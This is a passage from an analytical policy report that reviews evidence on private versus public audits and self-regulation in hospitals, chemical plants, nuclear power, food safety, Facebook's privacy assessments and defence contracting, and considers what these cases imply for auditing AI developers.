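Better practice also doesn't guarantee better outcomes. *Promoting professional behaviour change in healthcare* covers 18 reviews of a related technique, giving doctors reminders while they work. In 14 of them, the evidence suggested that reminders improved the process of care. Of the 11 reviews that reported effects on patients' health, only four found a benefit. Some of the others may have covered studies too small to detect one, but the results would also look like this if doctors often followed the reminders without helping their patients much.

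These trials are the best evidence for the candour view because they show that people sometimes act on criticism the public never sees. But the participants were well placed to act. A doctor who learns that she has been forgetting a drug can prescribe it the next morning, and probably wants to, while an engineer who learns that a safeguard is weak may need several managers' permission to delay a release.

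### Private and public reports in Wisconsin

In autumn 2001, a cooperative of employers in Madison, Wisconsin, published *QualityCounts*, a report comparing 24 local hospitals on deaths and complications. It used simple symbols, listed the best hospitals first, and went out with the local newspaper. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) compared this public feedback with private feedback. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report.

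The 24 hospitals in the public report were selected by location rather than at random, so only the comparison between a private report and no report is a randomised trial. The three groups were similar in size and earlier performance, but Hibbard and colleagues acknowledge that the 24 may have been more responsive because they had already dealt with the cooperative's efforts to improve care.

About nine months later, the researchers asked hospitals what they were doing to improve. In maternity care, where scores varied most, hospitals in the public report were carrying out an average of 3.4 of seven listed activities. Hospitals with a private report knew just as much about their own results but averaged 2.5, and those with no report averaged 2.0. The gap was much wider for heavy bleeding after birth, which hospitals considered a major cause of their low scores. Among low-scoring hospitals,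 88% of those in the public report were working to reduce such bleeding, compared with 27% of those with a private report and 9% of those with none.

Managers at the publicly rated hospitals were also the most hostile to the report and had the least confidence in its data, especially if their own hospital had scored badly. Managers who had received private reports viewed it most favourably. People seem to accept criticism more readily in private, as the candour view suggests, but the hospitals that received private reports did less in response than the publicly rated ones.

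Publication directed effort to the subjects the report covered. When the researchers asked about quality improvement in general, all three groups named much the same priorities, such as pain control and preventing falls.

The survey relied on hospitals' own accounts of their work. In *Hospital Performance Reports*, Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005) checked deaths and complications over the next two years. Of the eight hospitals in the public report that started with poor maternity scores, seven no longer had poor scores at follow-up. Two-thirds of the poor performers that had received a private report still had poor scores, and the proportion was almost as high among those with no report. On this measure, private reports did very little for the hospitals that most needed to improve.

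A second analysis, which adjusted for hospital size and for differences in how much scores varied, was more favourable to private reports. Hospitals that received a private report improved more than hospitals that received nothing, and about as much as those in the public report. Public reports did better than private ones only when the researchers left out a large regional hospital, the only one in the public group whose rating had fallen. A general claim about publication is hard to justify on the basis of that exclusion.

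This study's evidence for publication is therefore suggestive at best. The evidence for private reports has the advantage of randomisation but depends on which analysis one prefers. A cautious reading is that private reports helped the average hospital a little and did little for the worst hospitals.

Hibbard and colleagues found no sign that patients moved from badly rated hospitals to better ones after the report was published. But two years later, people who had seen or heard about the report were still better than others at naming the hospitals with good and bad ratings. Managers at low-scoring hospitals had expected the report to harm their hospital's public image but not its share of patients. If the hospitals were motivated by reputation, publication can put pressure on an organisation that isn't losing customers, though these hospitals were non-profits that relied partly on donations.

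### Early and late publication in Ontario

Tu, Donovan and colleagues (2009), in *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care*, randomly assigned 86 hospital organisations in Ontario, Canada, to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The reports showed how often each hospital gave recommended treatment to patients with heart attacks or heart failure. Television, radio and newspapers covered the first set heavily, reaching an estimated audience of more than 12 million people.

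From April 2004 to March 2005, before the second set of results was published, the researchers measured treatment again in both groups. For heart attacks, hospitals in the early group had gone from giving 57.4% of recommended treatment to 65.6%, while hospitals still awaiting publication had gone from 56.5% to 63.6%. After adjustment, the difference between the groups was only 1.5 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 5.1. The difference for heart failure was smaller still.

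Publication did prompt hospitals to act. In the early group, 73% of hospitals said they had started at least one project to improve heart-attack care in response to the first report, compared with 47% of the others. In AI-audit terms, many hospitals changed their procedures, but the changes did not measurably improve care across the treatments that Tu and colleagues tracked.

However, the share of heart-attack patients who died within 30 days fell from 11.7% to 9.8% in the early group, while it stayed at 12.2% in the late group. After adjustment, the gap was 2.5 percentage points, which was barely statistically significant. Tu and colleagues examined many secondary outcomes, and a few would probably have reached significance by chance.

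But the fall in deaths could also be real. Tu and colleagues suggest that many local changes may have combined to save lives. Ten hospitals, for example, began to let emergency doctors give clot-dissolving drugs without first consulting a specialist. If such changes were responsible, the average of 12 treatment measures did not capture the most important improvements. A standard scorecard for AI developers could likewise leave out an important fix, or give a high score for many unimportant ones.

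### How the hospital results fit together

The Wisconsin and Ontario results conflict less than they first appear to. In both places, hospitals reported more improvement work after publication. In Wisconsin, the strongest effects were at hospitals with poor scores and concerned one or two problems that the report had exposed. In Ontario, Tu and colleagues averaged the results of good and bad hospitals over many treatments. If a hospital concentrated on two of 12 equally weighted treatments and improved each by 12 percentage points, its average would rise by only two points. Tu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a difference of about five points.

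The comparison groups also differed. In Wisconsin, the hospitals that received a private report or no report weren't about to appear in a public one. In Ontario, the hospitals in the late group knew their results would be published too, and several began improving after seeing the coverage of the first group. If publication caused improvement in both groups, the gap between them would understate its effect.

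Timing and presentation may also have mattered. The Ontario reports described treatment given about three to five years earlier, so a manager could dismiss a bad result as out of date. They were also a one-off, whereas hospitals in Wisconsin expected another public report within two years. Hibbard and colleagues think the first Wisconsin report had an effect partly because of this expectation, along with its wide distribution and simple ranking.

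The hospitals in Wisconsin's public report were not chosen at random, so they may have improved for reasons unrelated to publication. Ontario's trial was better protected against that error and should carry more weight on whether publication improves average care. Neither study is a fully randomised comparison of public and private feedback. In Ontario, the late group didn't get a confidential report while it waited.

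### What carries over to AI developers

A similar trial would be hard to run at AI developers, partly because there are so few of them. With six developers, there are only 20 ways to choose three for an audit. Even if all three audited companies later had better safety records than all the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. A real trial would probably give a less clear result, which would provide almost no evidence about whether audits work.

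Researchers could instead randomise within a company. A developer with 40 safeguards could randomly select 20 for an outside audit, then compare how many in each half failed over the following year. But engineers who heard about the audit might also repair the other 20, which would make the audit look less useful than it was. Some of Ontario's late group similarly improved before their own results came out.

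Measurement is another obstacle, because AI evaluations are less consistent than the pollution tests in Gujarat. Back-checks worked there because the auditor and the checker measured the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same methods. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) used AI models to audit other models for bad behaviour. Two of the auditors, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5, disagreed widely about how often the same DeepSeek model complied with harmful requests. If two human auditors differed as much, it would be hard to know whether one had been lenient or had merely asked different questions.

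The model may also change before anyone can repeat the test. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out that companies alter, replace and retire their models as they choose, while New York City accepts a test of AI recruiting software as evidence for up to a year. A back-check at a developer would need access to the version the auditor examined, and probably to their exact test questions.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which whoever pays for monitoring secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. A developer's board or a regulator could test auditors this way, without an agreed measure of safety, by having someone plant a flaw in a test copy of a model or leave a gap in a set of records. The test would show whether auditors can find flaws and are willing to report them, but not whether the company repairs real ones.

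The hospital evidence applies less well to findings that are expensive to act on. Prescribing a forgotten drug costs a hospital little, and few people there would object. Some findings at AI developers are similar, such as a safeguard that nobody remembered to test, and private feedback could plausibly be enough to correct them. A developer that would have to delay a major release to act on a finding is more like a factory that must buy new equipment to stop polluting. In Gujarat, the plants that cleaned up were mostly those facing severe penalties, and the hospital trials provide no evidence that private feedback alone would persuade a company to give up a lot of revenue.

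A reform like Gujarat's would also need someone with the authority to impose it. Proposals to pay AI auditors from a common fund adopt one part of the reform, but auditors would still have a reason to please developers who could reject them. Duflo and colleagues add that auditors may need assignments longer than a year where a client's operations take time to learn, as an AI developer's surely do. They also note that auditors have more reason to protect their reputation in a market with few audit firms, as is the case in AI auditing today. But they point out that in recent American experience, even very concentrated audit markets did not keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

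No organisation in these studies sought scrutiny on its own initiative. Gujarat's plants were legally required to undergo audits, and Wisconsin's hospitals received reports they had not requested. In Ontario, researchers approached all 86 eligible hospital organisations, and all agreed to take part. The trials therefore show how fairly ordinary organisations respond to scrutiny. AI developers, however, currently choose whether to be audited, and those that do may be unusually willing to act on the findings or unusually confident that the findings will be mild.

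## How companies in voluntary programmes compared with those outside them

American factories choose whether to join voluntary environmental programmes, much as AI developers choose whether to let auditors in. Researchers have compared factories that joined with factories that did not. All these comparisons risk selection bias, so their reliability depends heavily on how each study dealt with it.

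### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no level of performance. For example, the pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper.

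Responsible Care was a large test of self-assessment backed by private pressure from peers. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied mainly on reputation and embarrassment, including at closed meetings where chief executives could see which companies were lagging.

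King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. American law requires factories above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals every year, whether or not they belong to a voluntary programme. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They worked out how much pollution was normal for a plant of a given size and type, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.

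The companies in Responsible Care were larger and better known than those outside it, and they polluted more than was normal for their line of business. King and Lenox compared rates of improvement, because a simple comparison of pollution levels would have made the programme look harmful even if it had worked. After adjusting for each company's size, fame, line of business and starting level of pollution, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

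They also found that the association's members and other companies had been improving at about the same rate up to 1989, before the programme began. From 1990, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among companies outside the programme and by less than two points among members. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so someone who knew only that total could easily have credited Responsible Care with the progress.

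The evidence that Responsible Care did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that test can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. The programme may also have reduced pollution, though only among non-members, by drawing critics' attention to them.

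King and Lenox favour the explanation that membership made good and bad companies look alike and gave a company evidence of care to point to after an accident. A company could get both benefits without changing its factories, which is the simplest form of decoupling. Companies also had to adopt Responsible Care to belong to the industry's association, which lobbied for them and offered other benefits. Some members may not have wanted the programme at all, so it is weaker evidence about companies that actively seek scrutiny.

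The industry later tightened its rules. Its representative told The Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party verification. King has since written, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that according to a federal report his research with Lenox helped the programme achieve its promise. If so, a published study by outsiders prompted a reform that years of self-assessment had failed to produce. These changes to rules and procedures don't show that members went on to pollute less.

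Responsible Care was not the only voluntary programme with disappointing results. A meta-analysis by Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides of George Mason University, covering more than 30,000 firms, found that companies in voluntary programmes did worse than those outside, according to a trade-press report, Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008). If dirtier companies tended to join and the original researchers did not fully allow for this, the combined result would be too pessimistic. Darnall and Sides also distinguished programmes in which companies monitor themselves from those with outside certification, and studies of the best-known certified programme suggest that this distinction matters.

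### Outside certification under ISO 14001

ISO 14001, launched in 1996, is an international standard for managing a site's effect on the environment. To earn a certificate, a factory reviews its environmental practices, writes a plan, makes named people responsible for it and sets up a way to correct problems. Companies may declare on their own that they meet the standard, but the organisation behind it strongly encourages them to hire an outside auditor, who returns every year. The system and first audit typically cost $25,000 to $100,000 per site, and sometimes more. Like Responsible Care, ISO 14001 doesn't require a factory to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules.

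Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, examined 3,709 American factories subject to clean-air laws, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. Certified factories spent 11.4% of 2000 and 2001 in breach of the rules, compared with 12.5% for the others, a difference of only 1.1 percentage points. After they adjusted for which factories had sought certificates, the difference grew to more than seven percentage points, or roughly 25 days a year.

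The adjustment first estimates how likely each factory was to seek a certificate, given its size, past violations, inspections, neighbourhood and state laws. Factories that had broken the rules about half the time were more likely to seek one than those that had always or never broken them. The adjustment then compares violations at factories that did and did not seek a certificate, allowing for unmeasured differences, such as how conscientious the manager is, that could affect both that choice and later behaviour.

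To separate the effect of the certificate from such differences, the method needs a factor that makes factories join but doesn't otherwise affect whether they obey the rules. Potoski and Prakash used the amount of pollution a factory released, reasoning that American clean-air rules mostly prescribe equipment and paperwork, so a factory can release a lot without breaking them. This is plausible but debatable, since a dirty factory may also have more equipment that can fail. The result held without this assumption, but it then depended on the hidden differences following a particular statistical pattern, which nobody can check directly.

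Nearly all of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. If the estimate is right, certified factories would have been in breach about 19% of the time without certification, far more often than the average factory. Anyone who doubts this figure has little reason to believe the effect is large.

Recorded violations are also an imperfect measure of behaviour, because regulators decide whether a factory is in breach. All nine regulators whom Potoski and Prakash interviewed saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, and one called it the "gold standard". Inspectors who trust certified factories might look less hard for violations, which would give those factories better records even if they behaved no better.

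*Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* compared thousands of American factories and found that those adopting ISO 14001 already had better environmental performance, and improved further afterwards. Potoski and Prakash found instead that factories with middling compliance records were the most likely to adopt it. The findings may differ because a factory can pollute little for its size and still break rules about permits and paperwork. Both studies found an improvement after accounting for which factories adopted the standard, so selection alone is less likely to explain either result.

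Neither study shows that the auditor was responsible for the difference. Certified factories also adopt a new management system, have a reputation to protect and face a large expense, which alone may deter companies that want only the certificate. Potoski and Prakash suggest that the management system reduces accidental violations, while the audit discourages deliberate ones. Managers and regulators repeatedly told them that the outside audit guarded against shirking. This explanation is reasonable, but it rests on interviews, and the study didn't compare certified factories with others that adopted the same system without an auditor.

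Certificates for goods produced in an environmentally friendly way have a weaker record. *The Evidence Base for Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts of “Sustainable” Certification* found 37 relevant studies, of which only 14 used methods likely to give credible results. Only six of those 14 found any environmental or social benefit, though some of the other eight may have been too small to detect one. The review is still a reason not to assume that a certificate improves what it covers.

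### Companies that report their own violations

Some writers propose safe harbours for AI developers. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already offers a precedent in its Audit Policy, which reduces fines for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them.

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and more likely to involve a failure to file a report. Companies may keep quiet about their worst findings, or missing paperwork may be easier to find from the inside. Either way, a large number of voluntary reports is poor evidence that companies are uncovering their most dangerous problems.

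Companies that report minor violations might still be improving in other ways. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared factories that reported their own violations with similar factories that had not. The self-reporting factories later complied better with regulations and improved their environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less often. Fewer inspections could by themselves produce a cleaner compliance record, so the improvement in environmental performance is more convincing. A 2008 working paper by Toffel and Short had found fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution at self-reporting factories, which is closer to a direct measure of harm.

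That earlier paper also found the benefit only among factories with clean records. Those with a history of violations showed no such improvement after promising to police themselves. But in the trials of feedback to doctors, the weakest performers tended to gain the most. A factory that keeps breaking the law may have managers who don't mind doing so, or no money for repairs. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every AI developer with a private audit would be right to do so only for the careful ones.

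*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined why some companies keep their promises. Factories were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible because a company can face frequent inspections without having signed up to escape a particular penalty, whereas a company that signs up for that reason gets what it wanted by joining.

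*Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) was less encouraging. It found that audits had little lasting effect on whether factories in Michigan obeyed hazardous-waste rules. This doesn't necessarily contradict the air pollution studies, which covered different rules and time spans. Audits may lead a factory to label its waste drums correctly this year without changing whatever caused the mistake, so the benefit would fade as staff and products changed. Or the audits may have been too shallow to find much.

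Some American states went further than the EPA and gave companies legal privilege or immunity for what their audits uncovered. In Potoski and Prakash's data, factories in these states were no more likely to seek ISO 14001 certificates, and the share of time they spent in breach of clean-air rules was about six percentage points higher. Potoski and Prakash warn that the laws may not have caused this, because states with poor records may have been more likely to pass them. Still, the data provide no evidence that legal protection alone leads companies to seek audits.

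### What carmakers learned from recalls

Car recalls provide the best observational evidence that it matters whether a company acts by choice. American carmakers usually recall faulty models on their own initiative, but sometimes the safety regulator pushes them into it. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) found that companies learned more after voluntary recalls than after compelled ones, as measured by how many recalls the regulator later forced on the same company.

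The researchers attribute this to how companies respond to pressure. Suppose a carmaker's engineers discover that a brake hose cracks in cold weather, and managers decide to recall the car. Because they chose the recall, they have a reason to find out how the hose got through testing, and they may change the tests for every other model. If the regulator forces the recall, the same managers may spend months disputing the evidence. Lawyers take charge, people defend their past decisions, and the company only replaces the hose. In Argyris and Schön's terms, the company that chose the recall questions its rules, while the company that was forced into it only corrects an error.

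The result could have other explanations. Well-run companies may both catch faults early and make fewer of them, in which case voluntary recalls would be a sign of good management and companies would learn nothing from them. Researchers can control for a company's size and past record, but not for everything that makes it well run. The two kinds of recall may also involve different faults. Companies are more likely to resist a recall when the repair is expensive or the evidence is unclear, and those faults may be harder to learn from regardless of who starts the recall.

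The third explanation is that the measure, forced recalls, can fall without cars becoming less faulty. For example, a carmaker's new models might have ten serious faults every year. One year the company makes four recalls voluntarily and the regulator forces three more. The next year it makes eight before the regulator can act, and the regulator forces one. Forced recalls have fallen from three to one because the company acted faster. Drivers still benefit, since faulty cars come off the road sooner.

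Voluntary recalls are also less voluntary than an AI developer's decision to hire an auditor. Carmakers know that the regulator can order a recall if they do nothing, and that owners and their lawyers will notice crashes. The study therefore compares companies that acted before the regulator did with companies that waited, and all of them were under outside pressure. Its result fits the view that people learn more from problems they choose to confront, but the carmakers may have made that choice partly because of the regulator.

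### The part played by outside checks

Across these studies, programmes did better when someone outside the company could check its claims. Responsible Care had no such check during the years King and Lenox studied, and membership brought no measurable gain. ISO 14001 usually involved an auditor, and certified factories seem to have improved. The companies that reported themselves to the EPA had no auditor, but a regulator could inspect them at any time. King similarly names impartial evaluation and pressure from regulators or campaigners as features of effective programmes. He and Lenox cited nuclear peer review, in which a government regulator backed the industry's own inspectors, as self-regulation that appeared to work.

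Several results don't fit the pattern that programmes with outside checks work better. Most of the credible studies of product labels found no benefit even though the labels depend on certification, and the audits in Michigan had little lasting effect in a state with its own inspectors. Potoski and Prakash cite an early study of the EPA's 33/50 programme, which asked companies to cut their releases of certain toxic chemicals. Participants' releases of those chemicals fell significantly without any certificate. They also cite a study of electric utilities that promised the government to reduce their carbon emissions, which did no better than utilities that made no promise. The 33/50 programme had numerical targets and a public register of each company's releases, so outsiders could judge its success without sending in an auditor.

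Selection bias may affect the comparison between programmes. A company that pays for ISO 14001 auditors has shown more commitment than one that adopts Responsible Care to stay in a trade association. Outside checks may therefore work partly by keeping out companies that would not have tried to improve. That would still help customers choose between suppliers, but requiring the same audit of every company would then achieve less than these studies suggest.

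A developer that writes its own safety framework, chooses its own thresholds and reports on its own progress is doing much what chemical companies did under Responsible Care in the 1990s. A developer that also hires an outside auditor is closer to ISO 14001, for which the evidence is better but far from conclusive. But every programme here operated alongside environmental laws and inspectors that AI developers mostly do not face, and Potoski and Prakash expressly decline to claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if those laws were weaker. There is also no register of harm from AI models comparable to the one for toxic chemicals, so outsiders could not measure whether a developer was falling behind its competitors, as members of Responsible Care did for years.

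## Confidential audits in other industries that events later tested

Outsiders can rarely judge a confidential audit, but sometimes an accident, a leak or a government inspection later reveals what the auditors missed, or what the company did with their findings. This has happened at nuclear power stations, food producers, technology companies and defence contractors.

These cases make audits look worse than they are, because failures become public more readily than successes. They are better evidence of how confidential audits fail than of how often they fail. If auditors got 40 of 50 dangerous farms to clean up (invented numbers) and one of the other ten poisoned its customers, newspapers would report only the poisoning.

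### Peer review at nuclear power stations

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the government's rules was not enough and that the nuclear industry should also police its own standards. The utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they pay for and govern. According to a report by the government regulator, the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, INPO's board has consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents from member companies. (NRC stands for Nuclear Regulatory Commission.)

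The US Congress's audit office, the GAO, examined the arrangement in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO's reviewers evaluated each plant about every 17 months, using standards stricter than the law. The institute had no legal power over the utilities and relied on pressure from their peers. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes private meetings at which chief executives saw how their plants' ratings compared with everyone else's. The title refers to the utilities' fear that one more serious accident, at any plant, could ruin them all.

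INPO's reports went to the utilities and to an insurer they sponsored, which covered plant damage and the cost of replacement power. The NRC's inspectors at the plants could read the reports but couldn't take copies or base regulatory action on them. The NRC had also agreed not to publish the reports without INPO's consent.

INPO's officials told GAO that staff would be less open with reviewers if the reports were public, and that a utility facing public criticism would become defensive and aim only to meet legal requirements. They also said that because INPO compared plants with the best practice, its reports listed shortcomings even at plants that broke no rules, and newspaper readers might mistake these for violations.

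But secrecy also deprived the public of safety information. When INPO had already warned utilities about a fault, the NRC sometimes decided that its own public notice was unnecessary. It did this about 12 times in two years, compared with about 180 notices it issued. In one case, utilities learned about problems with a type of relief valve, but the public didn't learn that the problems might affect other plants. GAO recommended that the NRC issue its notices whether or not INPO had already warned utilities.

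The NRC's staff thought well of INPO's work, and in 1982 the agency cut back one kind of inspection because INPO was doing similar, more comprehensive reviews. The NRC's inspections examined how managers controlled operations and maintenance, and they had the weakness that Power describes in audits of control systems. The NRC inspected the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio this way in 1984, but a series of equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC then switched to examining individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing.

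The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows what could happen when a utility ignored INPO. In December 1985 the institute concluded that the performance of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, was continuing to decline, according to a chronology by the campaign group TMIA. INPO, which had evidently criticised the company before, followed up with a letter. In March 1987 the NRC confirmed allegations that operators were sleeping on duty in the control room. NRC (1988) testified that the practice was pervasive and that shift supervisors and operations managers knew about it. The agency ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March, 15 months after INPO's finding.

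The NRC's chairman then rebuked the company's executives and told them that the plant would not restart soon, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported. INPO's president called Peach Bottom an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. His reviewers had correctly seen that the plant was in decline, but neither their reports nor pressure from other utilities made the company fix it. Utilities probably took INPO's criticism more seriously afterwards, because every chief executive had seen how expensive ignoring it could be.

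Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement at American plants after Three Mile Island. The NRC was also tightening its rules in those years, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed.

### High scores before food poisoning

Food manufacturers and shops typically require their suppliers to get a safety certificate from a private auditor. Lytton and McAllister (2014), in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing*, point out that the supplier pays and wants the cheapest certificate it can get, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat did. The supplier's customers see the result, but the people who eat the food usually don't.

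Marler Clark's *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors* (2009) describes a private inspector's visit in spring 2008 to a Georgia plant owned by the Peanut Corporation of America, which supplied large food companies. The company's products later caused a salmonella outbreak. *Private inspections of food companies seen as weak* (Alonso-Zaldivar, 2009) reports that documents released by a House subcommittee showed inspectors working for the company had missed long-standing sanitary problems. An auditor had rated the plant "superior". At the hearing, a congressman held up a photograph of a dead rodent and a certificate of achievement, both from the company. The company had also knowingly shipped contaminated products, which is hard for an inspector who depends on a company's cooperation to discover.

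Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado, seems to have been careless rather than deceitful. In August 2010 a private auditor gave it a score of 95% and a "superior" rating. When one of the two brothers who owned the farm asked how to improve, the auditor pointed to the tank of recirculating, chlorinated water in which it washed its melons. The brothers later installed a system built to clean potatoes. According to federal prosecutors, this system could include a chlorine spray, but the farm never used one. The audit seems to have contributed to the change, which made the washing procedure more dangerous.

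The next audit took place on 25 July 2011. The farm had hired PrimusLabs, which subcontracted the work, and the subcontractor's auditor gave the farm a score of 96%. Marler notes in *The Deadly 2011 Cantaloupe Listeria Outbreak* that the auditor identified several deficiencies but marked "total compliance" for much of the equipment that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later criticised. The first illness followed within days. The outbreak was one of the deadliest foodborne outbreaks in the United States.

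Food Safety News' *Process and Substance in Third Party Food Safety Audits* (2014) reports that the FDA considered the audit seriously deficient, while the audit company insisted that its auditor had done his job with great care. Both could be right if the auditor carefully applied a poor checklist. According to barfblog's *Hairnets and pole barns*, PrimusLabs also argued that nobody had hired it to test for microbes and that people would have bought and eaten the melons whatever the score. If so, even an accurate audit would not have protected them, because no one was waiting for its result before selling the fruit.

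The brothers' business went bankrupt, and they sued PrimusLabs for negligence and deceptive trade practices, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *Challenges to Third Party Food Safety Audits and Certification* (2013) describes. Kroger, a supermarket chain that faced a claim over a customer's death, also took legal action against the auditor. Such lawsuits give auditors a reason to be stricter, but may also lead them to promise to check less.

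### Facebook's privacy assessments

A 2012 order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Facebook to have an outsider assess its privacy practices every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, the Daily Herald reported. The reports went to Facebook's management and the FTC. The public saw almost nothing of them for years, and saw a redacted copy of the 2017 report only after EPIC (2018), a privacy group, requested it under freedom of information law.

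PwC (2018) concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had operated "with sufficient effectiveness" during the two years to February 2017. In 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested its users' data, according to MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. The harvesting affected 87 million people. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* notes that it is unclear whether Facebook told its assessors. Anyone who relies on such a report should worry that the assessors either missed what management already knew or were told and didn't think it changed their conclusion.

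The assessors had a narrow task. Facebook's management asserted that its privacy programme was working, and PwC examined that assertion using criteria specific to the company and methods that included interviews, observation and inspection. If a company's criteria require it to have rules for app developers and to review complaints about them, an assessor could confirm that both procedures exist without asking what happened to data that a developer had already taken. A company can have working controls and a serious privacy failure at the same time, because harvested data can cause harm long after the company has changed the rules that allowed it to be taken.

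The FTC depended on the assessors for much of its information and had no inspectors at Facebook who could have contradicted them. This may be why receiving every report did not lead to the better result one might expect on the leverage view. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to do this kind of oversight "on the cheap".

In 2019, after the scandal, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and the FTC imposed a stricter order. The order barred assessors from relying primarily on management's assertions and required them to gather and test evidence themselves. Critics had been able to see how much the earlier assessments left to management only because the FTC redacted the report instead of keeping all of it secret.

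### What the Global Network Initiative could not examine

The Global Network Initiative began in 2008 as a voluntary body in which technology companies worked with human rights groups, investors and academics to protect free expression and privacy. Its members held confidential discussions, and outside assessors examined how companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo handled government demands. The initiative's *GNI Presents 2013 Annual Report* (2014) records that a public report on the assessments of those three companies came out in January 2014. The initiative's board found all three compliant with its principles.

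By then, however, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and founding member, had left. In June 2013 newspapers had begun publishing leaked documents about surveillance by the US National Security Agency. In its resignation letter that October, EFF (2013) said it still valued the work that companies and human rights groups had done together. But it no longer believed that the companies could speak freely about their privacy and security systems, because the government had blocked them from sharing crucial information. It also doubted that any audit of a company, however independent, would uncover weaknesses created by secret government operations.

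Nobody outside could tell how much the assessors hadn't seen. A company might answer every question honestly and still be unable to mention a secret order, so a favourable report could be accurate about its procedures and misleading about its users' privacy. An auditor at an AI developer that does classified work for a government could face the same problem. The resignation doesn't show that the assessors did poor work on the material they could see, or that companies' procedures failed to improve.

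The initiative's confidential discussions depended on candour from both sides, and an outside group such as EFF could leave publicly if it doubted that candour. This put some pressure on the initiative, but once EFF left, it had no say in the assessments.

### Defence contractors that scored themselves

American defence contractors must meet 110 security requirements to protect sensitive government information on their computers. The requirements were compulsory, but for years the Department of Defense mostly relied on contractors to assess themselves, as the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) acknowledges.

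After defense contractors reported 248 cyber incidents in just over three years, the Department of Defense (DoD) Inspector General examined some of the contractors. Its *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) found that they did not consistently implement the requirements for protecting this information. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Inside Defense reported that military agencies had no process for verifying what contractors told them. The auditors selected 26 contractors but could evaluate only nine, according to NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), so the audit can't show how common the failures were.

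From late 2020 the department collected standardised scores. The Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) distinguished "Basic" assessments, which contractors did themselves, from "Medium" and "High" assessments, which the government did and whose scores deserved more confidence. Government assessors continued to find basic problems. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the ten requirements that contractors most often failed to meet. Five of these required contractors to look for their own weaknesses, such as by scanning for vulnerabilities, reviewing activity records and testing their incident response. A contractor that neglects these checks could easily overrate its security without lying.

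A later review by the inspector general seems even more damning, though the figures reported from it exaggerate how badly the contractors did across all their duties. Holland & Knight's *Department of Defense Issues Report Critical of Contractor Cybersecurity Compliance* (2023) lists eight common shortfalls among five contractors. The best contractor had four of them, and two had seven. These counts are high partly because the list includes only duties that contractors often failed at.

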